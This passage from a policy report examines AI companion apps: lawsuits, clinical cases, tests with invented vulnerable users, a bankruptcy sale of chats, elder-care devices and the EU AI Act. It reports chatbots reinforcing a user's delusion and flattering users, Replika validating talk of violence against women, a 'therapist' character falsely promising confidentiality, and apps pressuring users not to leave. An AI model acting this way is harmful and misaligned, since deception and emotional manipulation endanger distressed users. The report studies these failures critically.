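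In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. This early in a case, a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a legal remedy. Conway held that Character.AI counts as a product where the complaint concerns defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where it concerns ideas expressed in the app. The defendants had argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as free speech. Conway was "not prepared" to accept that "at this stage", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output.

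In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the ruling, partly because a defect in a chatbot cannot be described without discussing what it writes. That objection is fair when the claim is about one cruel sentence, but weaker when it is about a chatbot's general warmth. Kirk and colleagues adjusted warmth with a single number while users chose what to say, and a setting of that kind looks much more like product design than an opinion.

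A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia and all the defendants had agreed to settle before trial, and the defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it.

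Because the case settled, no jury weighed the boy's earlier mental health difficulties against the chatbot's influence. The settlement is poor evidence of how much each contributed, since a company may settle to avoid publicity and a family to avoid years in court, however strong the claim. Lawsuits making much the same accusation against ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app, were still under way in January. One concerns the death of a 16-year-old, for which OpenAI denies responsibility.

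Some reported links are weaker still. JURIST lists a 2024 school shooting in Wisconsin among the harms linked to Character.AI because the attacker had used the app. The app has millions of users, and some of them will commit crimes for unrelated reasons.

### Clinical reports of delusions

Clinicians have also described people whose delusions began or worsened while they were using chatbots heavily. BEUC cites psychiatric papers that argue a chatbot can blur a user's sense of reality by mirroring their emotions and affirming what they write over long conversations.

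In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital but later relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medication, losing sleep and returning to the chatbot. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but they cannot show whether she would have become ill without it.

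A Danish team led by Søren Østergaard published a broader study in 2026. They searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These figures don't establish the risk of harm, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and clinicians would have recorded it only when the subject came up. The notes also reflect clinicians' impressions of what made patients worse.

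Both studies are mainly about chatbots in general, so they are indirect evidence about companion apps. Companion apps may be worse on this point, since Kirk and colleagues' warmer models were also more sycophantic. Nobody has tested whether the added sycophancy affects people prone to psychosis, and deliberately exposing them to a flattering chatbot would be hard to justify.

### What cases can and cannot show

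A well-documented case can establish that a kind of harm happens. If the chat logs survive, investigators can see what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied and whether a warning appeared, so the case can also show which feature contributed. That may be enough to justify a simple fix. A company that learns its chatbot answered a suicidal user without offering a helpline should add one, even if this happened only once.

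These cases cannot show how often the harm happens, because people report the worst outcomes and the number of uneventful conversations is unknown. They also cannot show what would have happened without the app.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), US states told a court that the app had more than 20 million monthly users. Suppose those users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average. There would be

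20,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

even if the app had no effect whatever. If it prevented a tenth of them, there would be 1,800, and if it increased them by a tenth, 2,200. In all three situations, many bereaved families would find distressing conversations on a phone. Lawsuits alone could not tell a regulator which situation was the real one.

Distress, like loneliness, leads people to chatbots. JURIST cites an October 2025 OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. Some of those people will later harm themselves whatever the chatbot writes, but its replies may still make a difference.

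Health authorities face a similar problem with rare side effects of medicines. They use case reports to identify possible side effects, then compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. Doing the same for companion apps would mean linking the companies' usage records to hospital records with users' consent.

### Users who say a companion kept them alive

Some users say the apps helped them. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

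Thirty people in a thousand is a striking number, and a regulator who takes the families' accounts seriously should take these seriously too. But like the lawsuits, the survey has no comparison group, so we cannot know whether a friend, a helpline or the passing of the crisis would have had the same result. It also covered only people who were still using Replika, which leaves out anyone who quit in distress or died. The students used a version from before the current generation of language models.

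The same product may well save some people and endanger others, and the near-zero averages in the month-long trials would not show this. Either banning companions or leaving them unchanged could then lead to deaths, though of different people. Fixing particular features is less risky, since a helpline message, for example, is unlikely to reduce the benefit to the users whom Replika helped.

### Testing companions with invented users

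BEUC and students from Sciences Po's law clinic looked for such features directly. They invented three vulnerable users and had each talk to a single chatbot in sessions of about 30 minutes over six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026. The students did not follow a script, so that the conversations would develop as real ones do.

| Chatbot | Invented user | Safeguards that worked | Failures |
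|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | "Mark", who wanted a virtual girlfriend | Sent international helplines when the user confirmed suicidal thoughts | Gradually joined in with violent scenarios, and validated Mark's feelings when he talked of wanting to hit women |
| A "therapist" on Character.AI | "Maya", who wanted advice on her mental health and a violent relationship | Recognised the abuse and named it | Promised confidentiality, gave no clear referral to emergency help, and did not change its tone when a child was at risk |
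| Snapchat's My AI | "Anna", a minor | Refused romance and directed her to trusted adults and crisis services | Sometimes ended a distressing conversation abruptly |

Replika gave a special response to suicidal statements but did not reliably do so for talk of violence against others, and its early caution faded as the relationship developed. A company that tests only first conversations would miss this change. Replika also moved towards romance without being asked, even in its "friend" mode, and advertised its paid version at moments of high emotional or sexual involvement.

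The "therapist" character is the clearest example of a harmful design choice. Character.AI displayed a permanent notice below the text box that the character was not a real person, but the character gave inconsistent answers about whether it was a professional. It said it had professional obligations but met none of them. Someone in Maya's position might reasonably believe she had already told a professional about the danger.

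My AI did best, but Snapchat presents it as a helper for things like trivia and gift ideas, which makes it closer to a general-purpose chatbot than a companion. It was also the only one tested with a user who was openly a minor. Each invented user talked to only one chatbot, so the students could not separate the effect of the product from the effect of the user. For example, Replika might have handled Maya better or worse than the "therapist" did.

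BEUC also acknowledges that chatbots give different answers to the same message, that companies change them often, and that a student playing a lonely man may provoke replies that a real lonely man would not. The tests show that these failures can happen in ordinary use of the apps, but not how often they happen or whether anyone came to harm.

The students also checked how the apps kept out children. Character.AI and My AI rejected a user who gave too low an age, but accepted the same email address with a higher one. Both kept chatting when a tester hinted at being younger than declared. Shortly before the tests, in October 2025, Character.AI had announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s and introduce age verification. Replika blocked the email address of a user who gave too low an age, and asked a user who hinted at being underage to confirm that they were over 18.

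### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

Replika's stricter age check is probably partly a response to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which ordered the app to suspend its service there in February 2023. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the authority cited specific risks to children. In April 2025 the Garante fined the app's American maker, Luka, €5 million.

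The decision is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a company use personal data only if it has a justification listed in the law, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified its justification, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age check. It also did not accept a contract as justification for using children's data. According to a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, the Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the law.

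Data protection law was the first law applied to a companion app because it was already in force, while the AI Act was not yet law in February 2023, and because companion apps cannot work without personal data. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and the Garante could open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint.

The Garante also had much less to prove than Garcia, who would have had to show at trial that the app contributed to her son's death. It only had to show that Luka had broken data rules, whether or not any user had been harmed.

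For the same reason, the fine is not evidence either way on whether Replika harms its users. A company could write a clear privacy policy, check every user's age, obtain valid consent and still sell a character that pressures adults into staying. BEUC doubts that the consent would be valid, since a distressed person who is already attached to a chatbot is not choosing freely. If authorities adopted that view, the GDPR could apply to much more of how companion apps are designed.

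When the Garante announced the fine, it also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. A court is considering a challenge to the decision, and in the meantime the Garante is not applying one secondary penalty, the publication of the order.

### Who holds the conversations when a company fails

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI's maker filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it sells its assets under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns users that the platform will close if no buyer comes forward.

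Users' conversations were the company's most sensitive asset. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors. Some chats were sexual, and in others users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was tied to a profile, and the company had also assigned some users a risk score.

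Character.AI asked people in its privacy policy not to include sensitive information in their chats, according to BEUC. That is hard to reconcile with a "therapist" that promised to keep secrets. The company also used the information it collected to train its models, so deleting a chat may not remove all traces of it.

A hospital that closes must handle its patient records under health privacy law, but Character.AI was not a health provider, and it argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer of user data in its bankruptcy sale. Thirty-nine states and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint an independent ombudsman to advise on the data. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

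The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it. Its $10 million contract, examined in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), required a court order that let the chats move without further consent and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's assurances about privacy and age checks lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after that.

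Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. They argued that the buyer could resell data and ignore requests to delete it, even though Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bought a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. According to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors owns the buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the chats move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and characters. The sale also excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, which meets one of the states' main demands. The announcement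 states that the buyer will maintain high privacy standards, but this protects users much less than a duty in the court's order would. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

The sale also affects people who have not yet sued. The company sought to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under such a sale, someone harmed by an earlier conversation would generally have to claim against the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors, while the app continued under a new owner.

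Character.AI reminded people that they could delete their accounts, but users who do so to keep their secrets from a new owner also lose any character they have become attached to. Users under 18 have less choice, because the sale excludes their accounts. Nolan reported that when the company restricted minors' chats in 2025, lawyers for the families suing it were already worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect young people who had become dependent.

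A care service that gave its patients a commercial companion would face the same choice on their behalf. It could reduce the damage by holding the chat records itself and requiring the supplier to give months' notice before closing, so staff could arrange other company for the patients who would miss the companion most.

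## Companion agents in the care of older people

Public bodies in the United States and South Korea already give companion devices to older people who live alone, although Whitton treated the use of AI companions by care institutions as a future risk. Most of these devices take a physical form, such as a lamp or a doll, and some hold conversations using the same kind of language model as Replika. These programmes are the nearest thing to a test of Whitton's prediction that companions would lower standards of care, though they were not designed as one.

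### ElliQ in New York State

ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it to speak first, whereas a smart speaker waits for a command. Fortune (2026) reports that it can light up and talk when someone enters the room, suggest stretches, remind users to take medication and help them contact relatives. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes it as a consumer device not meant to diagnose or treat illness, so the company does not have to provide the evidence that regulators require for medical devices.

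Private customers pay a $250 joining fee and at least $40 a month for ElliQ. In May 2022 New York State announced that it would give more than 800 of the devices to older residents for free. In August 2023 the state's Office for the Aging and ElliQ's maker reported that the device had reduced loneliness by 95%. WAMC (2023) reports that Greg Olsen, who headed the office, called ElliQ cost-effective compared with other help for older people. According to The Robot Report, some users interacted with it more than 30 times a day.

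The 95% is probably the share of users who said they felt less lonely. It cannot be a fall in scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, because the 20-question version runs from 20 to 80 points, so even someone who went from the worst score to the best would improve by only 75%. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports a similar kind of figure from another ElliQ study, in which 80% of 173 people agreed after 30 days that they felt less lonely with the robot. People may well agree with such a statement when a state agency has just given them an expensive device.

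Small (2026) notes in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that the New York figure also covers only people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who stopped sooner, as some people probably did. In several studies, older people described robots that speak first as intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), from the trade body ICAA, attributes some of the pilot's results to unpublished data, which outsiders cannot check. The state had spent public money on the device and the company wanted to sell more of them, so both had reason to want good results.

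Other states have adopted ElliQ. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) lists Florida, Michigan and Washington, and in July 2026 Intuition Robotics (2026) announced statewide reimbursement in Washington. The New York pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many users would have felt better anyway, or how they would have done with a weekly visitor.

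### The Hyodol doll in South Korea

Hyodol is a soft doll that resembles a young grandchild. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea, some in nursing homes and others that governments rent out, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that 124 local governments use a similar doll called Chorong, one of Hyodol's competitors.

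The Hyodol doll has sensors in its head, hands, ears and body, and asks each day about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* explains that the doll passes this information to relatives and local welfare centres through an app. It holds conversations using ChatGPT and scripts written by the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, who based them on interviews with older people. Kim says users must consent before the company shares health-related recordings with welfare workers.

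Kim Ji-hee made the Hyodol doll needy because many older Koreans have worked all their lives to support a family and feel empty once nobody needs them. It greets a returning user with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day" and asks users to pat its head or share their snacks. Li suggested that the students who texted Sam missed the chance to give support, and Hyodol offers a simulated version of that chance. Its neediness may also make it harder to give up. One user, Jin Deok-soon, received the doll for a three-month trial and could not bear to return it. Another, Kim Choong-ki, felt "so empty" when his went away for a month's repair. Both spoke to The Korea Herald for *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026).

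The same article contains evidence both for and against displacement. Kim Choong-ki began getting up earlier and going out for walks because the doll nagged him. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a different robot, Dasom, said that conversations at senior centres rarely last long and that he wants to "come home quickly" to talk to it. Journalists met these users through a welfare programme that had chosen them, so the interviews cannot show which pattern is more common.

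The maker's own study followed about 1,230 older people living alone. After they used the doll, the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7% and the share at high risk of loneliness by 24.7%. The Korea Herald's account mentions no comparison group. Welfare centres tend to offer the doll to people who are doing badly, and some people recover from a bad patch without one. A welfare worker also sets up the doll and reads its reports, and that extra attention may help. *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) reported improvements among 186 depressed or isolated older Koreans after three months with a robot. That study also compared results before and after, and it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when any easing of restrictions could have lifted people's mood.

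Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* that earlier reviews of AI for loneliness reached inconsistent findings, and that the people, technologies, settings and outcome measures varied widely.

Researchers have also tried to use the doll's data to detect depression without involving a carer. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* reports that the method found most of the people at risk but raised many false alarms. In an invented example, if 100 of 1,000 users were depressed and the software flagged 90 of them along with 400 who were well, a nurse would have to contact 490 people to find the 90. Contacting them would take staff time, which a service may have bought the doll to save.

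### Eight randomised trials with older people

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, searched for randomised controlled trials and found eight, with 611 participants. They combined the results into one estimate through a meta-analysis. The effect is given as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. A negative value means that people with the technology ended up less depressed or less lonely than the comparison group.

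| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (3 trials, 95 people against 95) | −0.67 | −2.57 to 1.23 |
| Depression (7 trials, 275 people against 258) | −0.25 | −0.48 to −0.02 |
| Depression, programmes that train thinking skills | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.19 |
| Depression, programmes that offer companionship | −0.07 | −0.47 to 0.33 |

The loneliness result is too imprecise to show either benefit or harm. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the technology would be less lonely than 99% of the comparison group at one end of the interval and lonelier than 89% of it at the other, and neither effect is believable.

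The small number of people explains only part of this uncertainty. If the three trials had agreed, 95 people in each group would have given a margin of error of about 0.28. The actual margin is 1.90, nearly seven times as wide, because the trials disagreed and three results are too few to show how much such trials usually differ. Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance.

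The three trials tested very different things:

- In the United States, 50 people used a voice assistant's routines at least twice a day for 12 weeks.
- In Taiwan, 118 people with mild dementia attended a weekly half-hour group session with PARO, a robot seal that does not talk.
- In British care homes, 33 people spent up to three hours a day with a robot that adapted to their culture, for two weeks.

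An average of the eight trials does not describe any product a care manager could buy, and none of them tested Replika, ElliQ or Hyodol.

Gou and colleagues suggest several reasons why the technology did not reduce loneliness, such as older people noticing that a machine's empathy is shallow. That may be true, but the trials have not ruled out a reduction, so it is too early to look for reasons why the technology failed.

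The result on depression is more precise. An effect of 0.25 would mean that the average person using the technology did better than about 60% of the comparison group. Gou and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain, but it comes mainly from programmes that train memory and other thinking skills, including one computer application that had no companion. The estimate for companionship programmes is close to zero, though its interval includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm. The intervals for the two kinds of programme overlap, so the trials do not establish that training works better than companionship.

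Whitton was especially concerned about hospitals, where the evidence is even thinner. Older people can feel frightened and alone when they go home after a hospital stay and lose daily contact with nurses. Zhang and Qin found that studies of this transition rarely treated loneliness as a main outcome.

### Companion use and human contact in Guangzhou

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) examines how a person's human contacts change the link between AI companionship and loneliness. The study surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. In the past three months, 168 of them (39%) had used AI for company, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they are more like the British adults who turned to ChatGPT than like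 Replika's customers.

Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with three questions, which give a score from 3 to 9, and human contact with the Lubben-6, which runs from 0 to 30. After adjusting for age, income, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances, they estimated

loneliness of users − loneliness of non-users = −1.175 + 0.587 × (contact score − 15.7) ÷ 5

At the average contact score of 15.7, the second term is zero and users were 1.175 points less lonely. The gap was wider among people with fewer contacts and narrower among those with more.

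| Contact score | Predicted loneliness, non-users | Predicted loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Non-users with few friends and relatives were much lonelier than non-users with many, while among users the number of contacts made little difference to loneliness. Defenders of companions would predict this pattern if a chatbot partly makes up for a lack of friends and relatives.

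But the size of the gap is a reason for doubt. At average contact it is about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured right after a chat. A chatbot that helped this much would probably have produced clear results in the trials too. Much of the gap more likely existed before anyone opened the app. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones. The researchers adjusted for both, but could not adjust for an outgoing temperament or for how lonely people had been a year earlier. They also recruited through health centres and community activities, where the most isolated people seldom go.

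Among the 168 users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence by asking whether people found it hard to stop talking to the AI, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, and relied on it to manage their emotions. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, whereas how often people used the AI had no clear link with loneliness. Roughly, a user about a point and a half above average for dependence would be as lonely as a non-user with the same contacts. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and have not validated them, and loneliness may lead to dependence just as easily as dependence leads to loneliness.

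The survey gives care services a practical reason to ask about dependence as well as hours of use. It does not justify giving chatbots to the most isolated people on the assumption that they will benefit most.

### How a cheap substitute could lower standards

Whitton predicted that standards would fall but did not explain how. The most plausible explanation is a chain of events that begins with price.

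1. A companion device costs far less than a visitor, so a manager with a fixed budget buys devices and pays for fewer visits.
2. The service employs fewer carers, and those who remain spend their shifts on washing, lifting and medication. New carers get little practice in talking to someone who is frightened or confused, and experienced ones leave.
3. Managers and inspectors judge each service by comparing it with others. Once most services rely on devices, a daily chat with one counts as adequate company, and a service that still sends visitors looks extravagant.

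English courts judge a professional accused of negligence partly by whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would accept what they did, so a practice becomes easier to defend in court as it spreads. If a care service replaced staff with companion agents, reversing the change would be expensive because the service would have to recruit and train new staff. It might have to try if the agents' supplier went bankrupt.

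The first step is plausible. At a wage of $20 an hour, ElliQ's monthly fee would buy two hours of a visitor's time. Olsen has compared the device's cost with that of other help for older people, and a manager deciding what to cut would do the same. South Korea has another reason to buy devices, because a presidential committee has warned that the country could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* describes government subsidies for digital technology in old-age care as a response to staff shortages. A doll that fills a vacancy does not put a carer out of work, but it may reduce the pressure on the government to raise wages and recruit more carers.

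There is little evidence for the other two steps. The published results from New York and South Korea cover how users felt and include no count of staff or visits. The other evidence consists of warnings from people who know nursing, not measurements. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommends Hyodol to her patients, has seen it ease depression but fears that families will visit less if they think a device is looking after their parents. Bond, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*, warn that a focus on efficiency and standardisation may conflict with care that depends on relationships.

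Replacing people with machines does not always make care worse. Bond and colleagues describe a pilot on a British psychiatric ward where staff normally checked patients at night, as often as every 15 minutes. Optical sensors took over much of the checking, patients slept with less disturbance, and staff, patients and relatives accepted the change. The human contact those patients lost was mostly a nuisance. The erosion argument is therefore strongest for contact that patients value, such as conversation.

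Researchers could test the argument in South Korea, probably with existing records. Local governments there adopted Chorong at different times after a 2019 pilot in Seoul's Mapo district. Researchers could compare home visits, carers' hours and calls from relatives in districts that adopted the doll early with those in districts that had not yet adopted it. If visits fell faster in the early districts, that would support the first step of the argument. If visits held steady, the critics would have to explain why.

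### Deception, dignity and the carer's own growth

Philosophers made these objections long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In their 2006 paper *In the Hands of Machines?*, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that economic pressure would lead managers to cut staff whenever a robot saved labour. Even a robot that only cleaned floors would deprive some residents of a chat with the cleaner. In their view, it is naive to expect managers to spend the savings on more time with patients, even when the manufacturer recommends it.

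The Sparrows also objected to deception. They argued that most people want friends who care about them, not just the belief that they have such friends. A doll that says "I love you" can at most give an older person that belief. If the person believes the doll, the carers have deceived someone they should be looking after, and if not, the person still lacks a friend who cares. The Sparrows therefore considered it unethical to replace real company with an imitation, even when the older person enjoys it.

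This objection is stronger for some users than for others. A person with dementia may believe that the doll waits at home all day, but someone who treats it as a pleasant pretence is not deceived. The users who spoke to The Korea Herald called their devices "human" or "family", but people also call a dog family without mistaking it for a relative.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey listed six concerns about robots for older people in their 2012 paper *Granny and the Robots*:

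- less human contact;
- people feeling like objects and losing control over their lives;
- loss of privacy;
- loss of personal liberty;
- deception and infantilisation, meaning that carers treat adults like children;
- how far older people should be able to control the robots.

Hyodol raises several of these concerns at once. It is a doll for adults, it reports on their sleep and moods, and it tells them when to eat. Yet Kim Choong-ki, who at first found the nagging annoying, credits it with restoring order to his days. The Sharkeys thought robots could improve older people's lives, and even give them more chances to meet others, if governments and care providers introduced the robots with careful guidelines. Whether a doll offends someone's dignity depends partly on whether that person can turn off its reports and can refuse it without losing visits.

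In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Shannon Vallor argued that looking after people teaches carers patience, empathy and an understanding of mutual dependence, so a society that hands this work to machines may produce fewer people who are good at it. A trial that measured only patients could not detect this loss. Vallor's argument also adds a moral concern to the second step of the erosion argument, because the skills that disappear are part of carers' character as well as their job.

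Vallor's argument cannot justify leaving a patient lonely so that a carer has somebody to practise on. Vallor also recognised that exhausted carers learn little, and that machines could give them the relief they need to care well. A daughter who has slept because a sensor monitored her father overnight may be kinder to him the next day. The same device can therefore help carers if they use the time it saves to rest and visit, or harm them if their employer cuts their hours.

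### What defenders of companions reply

Many older people have no visitors for a companion device to replace. Kim Young-bun, who is 79, told AFP that before the doll came she went whole days without a conversation, until her mouth "almost felt stale from not speaking". In her case, the doll replaced a person only if the local government would otherwise have sent a visitor, and that depends on public spending.

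A companion device can help an older person even if it has no feelings. A reminder to take medication works whether or not the doll cares, and a voice in a dark house may help too. This is a good answer to the objection that comfort from an unfeeling machine must be false. It is a weaker answer to the Sparrows, who accept that people may feel better but think a friend provides more than that. Even a perfect trial would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns what people are owed.

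Some companions can also bring people together. ElliQ suggests calling relatives and friends, and *Finding ikigai* cites research on robots that encourage older people to take part in local activities as evidence that good design can reduce the worry about lost contact. A maker that sincerely wanted to bring people together would report how many calls and outings followed the suggestions. The Robot Report says that more than three quarters of interactions were about improving users' wellbeing, but this figure does not separate calls to family from stretching exercises.

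Patients may choose a companion agent for themselves. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and has been through a difficult divorce, told AFP that nothing is harder at her age than being hurt by people, and that her Hyodol doll never hurts her. Nobody has the right to make her join a lunch club, and overriding her choice to protect her dignity would be a worse indignity. But Bang could choose only from what the municipality offered, and her preference for a doll over an empty flat is little evidence of what she would choose if a kind visitor came every Tuesday. People with advanced dementia may not be able to choose at all, so relatives or managers choose for them, sometimes with cost in mind.

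The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants governments to invest in public AI companions to ease the load on health services. It adds that more than 16,000 people in England had waited over 18 months for mental health treatment, eight times as many as had waited that long for planned physical treatment. A public companion could avoid some of the worst commercial practices described earlier, since it would have no reason to sell upgrades to distressed users and its records would not be auctioned if a company failed.

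Public ownership would not answer the erosion argument, however, because the health service would then both buy the cheap substitute and employ the people it might replace. The proposal also concerns waiting lists for therapy. Patients on those lists have a condition and a place in a queue, whereas nobody has promised a visitor to an older person who wants company, however long they wait.

### A budget for thirty people or a hundred

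A made-up example shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose a council's budget can buy daily human contact for 30 older people or a chatbot for 100. Suppose also that human contact lowers loneliness by 7 points more than a cheap control, about the gap in the UBC experiment between texting a fellow student (9%) and the cheaper routines (2%). The total gain from human contact is 30 × 7 = 210 points. The chatbot does more good in total only if

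100 × gain per chatbot user > 210

so it must lower loneliness by more than 2.1 points per person compared with the same control.

That figure does not account for families who may visit less because a device is keeping their parent company. The chatbot would have to make up for that loss, assumed in the table to be 7 points for each parent affected.

| Chatbot users whose families withdraw | Gain the chatbot needs per person |
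|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points |
| 10 of 100 | 2.8 points |
| 30 of 100 | 4.2 points |

The UBC experiment favoured human contact, since the chatbot did no better than the journal, but it was too small to settle a difference of 2.1 percentage points. If the students' scores averaged about 40 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, as is typical for students, that difference is less than one point on the scale, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The margin of error was about three times as large. Students are also a poor guide to housebound people of 85, who might benefit from a visitor by far more than 7 percentage points, or might get some benefit from a chatbot.

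The required gain also depends on price. If the same money bought chatbots for 300 people, each would need to gain only 0.7 points, and at 1,000 people the figure would be 0.21. As chatbots become cheaper, they can win the comparison with a benefit too small for any user to notice. A manager could then end every visit in the district, as the critics fear, without making a mistake in any calculation.

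The totals don't show how the gains are shared. Giving 100 people a slightly better day is not obviously better than giving 30 people a friend, and the friendship may last, since the UBC students were more likely to keep texting a person than the chatbot after the experiment ended. The totals also leave out whatever the Sparrows and Vallor think a person loses when nobody visits.

The council could guarantee a minimum number of visits to everyone who has no regular company, and spend any remaining money on chatbots for people who want them. The chatbots would then compete for funding with other extras, such as a telephone line or a lunch club, and a fall in their price could no longer lead the council to take away anyone's visitor.

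## The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Member states decide how much to spend on visits to older people, but the EU regulates chatbots, mainly through the AI Act of 2024. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, requires the makers of some others to tell users they are dealing with AI, and leaves the rest alone. Two weeks before the humanists spoke, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) told MEPs in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* that the EU has no legal framework specific to companions, but that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may apply.

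How much of the AI Act applies to a companion app depends on the product's details. Suppose a small company sells Wren, a text companion app for adults. The company rents its language model from a larger firm, advertises to people who feel lonely, and has written a character who pleads with users when they try to leave.

### Manipulation and vulnerability

Article 5 contains the outright bans, which carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Two that have applied since February 2025 could affect Wren. The ban on manipulation has four conditions:

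1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of seriously impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Wren's pleas are arguably manipulative, because the company designed them to keep people from leaving. They are also typical of the market, since most of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested expressed sadness or applied pressure when a user planned to leave. A user who stays for another hour, or renews a subscription out of guilt, may well have taken a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

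Significant harm is much harder to establish. Wren's maker could cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that a month with a warm chatbot made no difference to emotional health on average. A regulator could reply that likely harm is enough, and that the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) include harm that builds up over time. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. But to act against Wren, the regulator would need evidence about Wren's own users, and the company holds most of it.

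The other ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with significant harm. The same 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness from "social or economic situation" on the ground that anyone can be lonely, and leave its exploitation to the ban on manipulation. So the ban on exploiting vulnerability could protect an isolated 80-year-old because of age, and perhaps someone whose long-term depression amounts to a disability, but not a lonely 40-year-old in good health. This gap affects the customers Wren is aimed at.

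### The high-risk list

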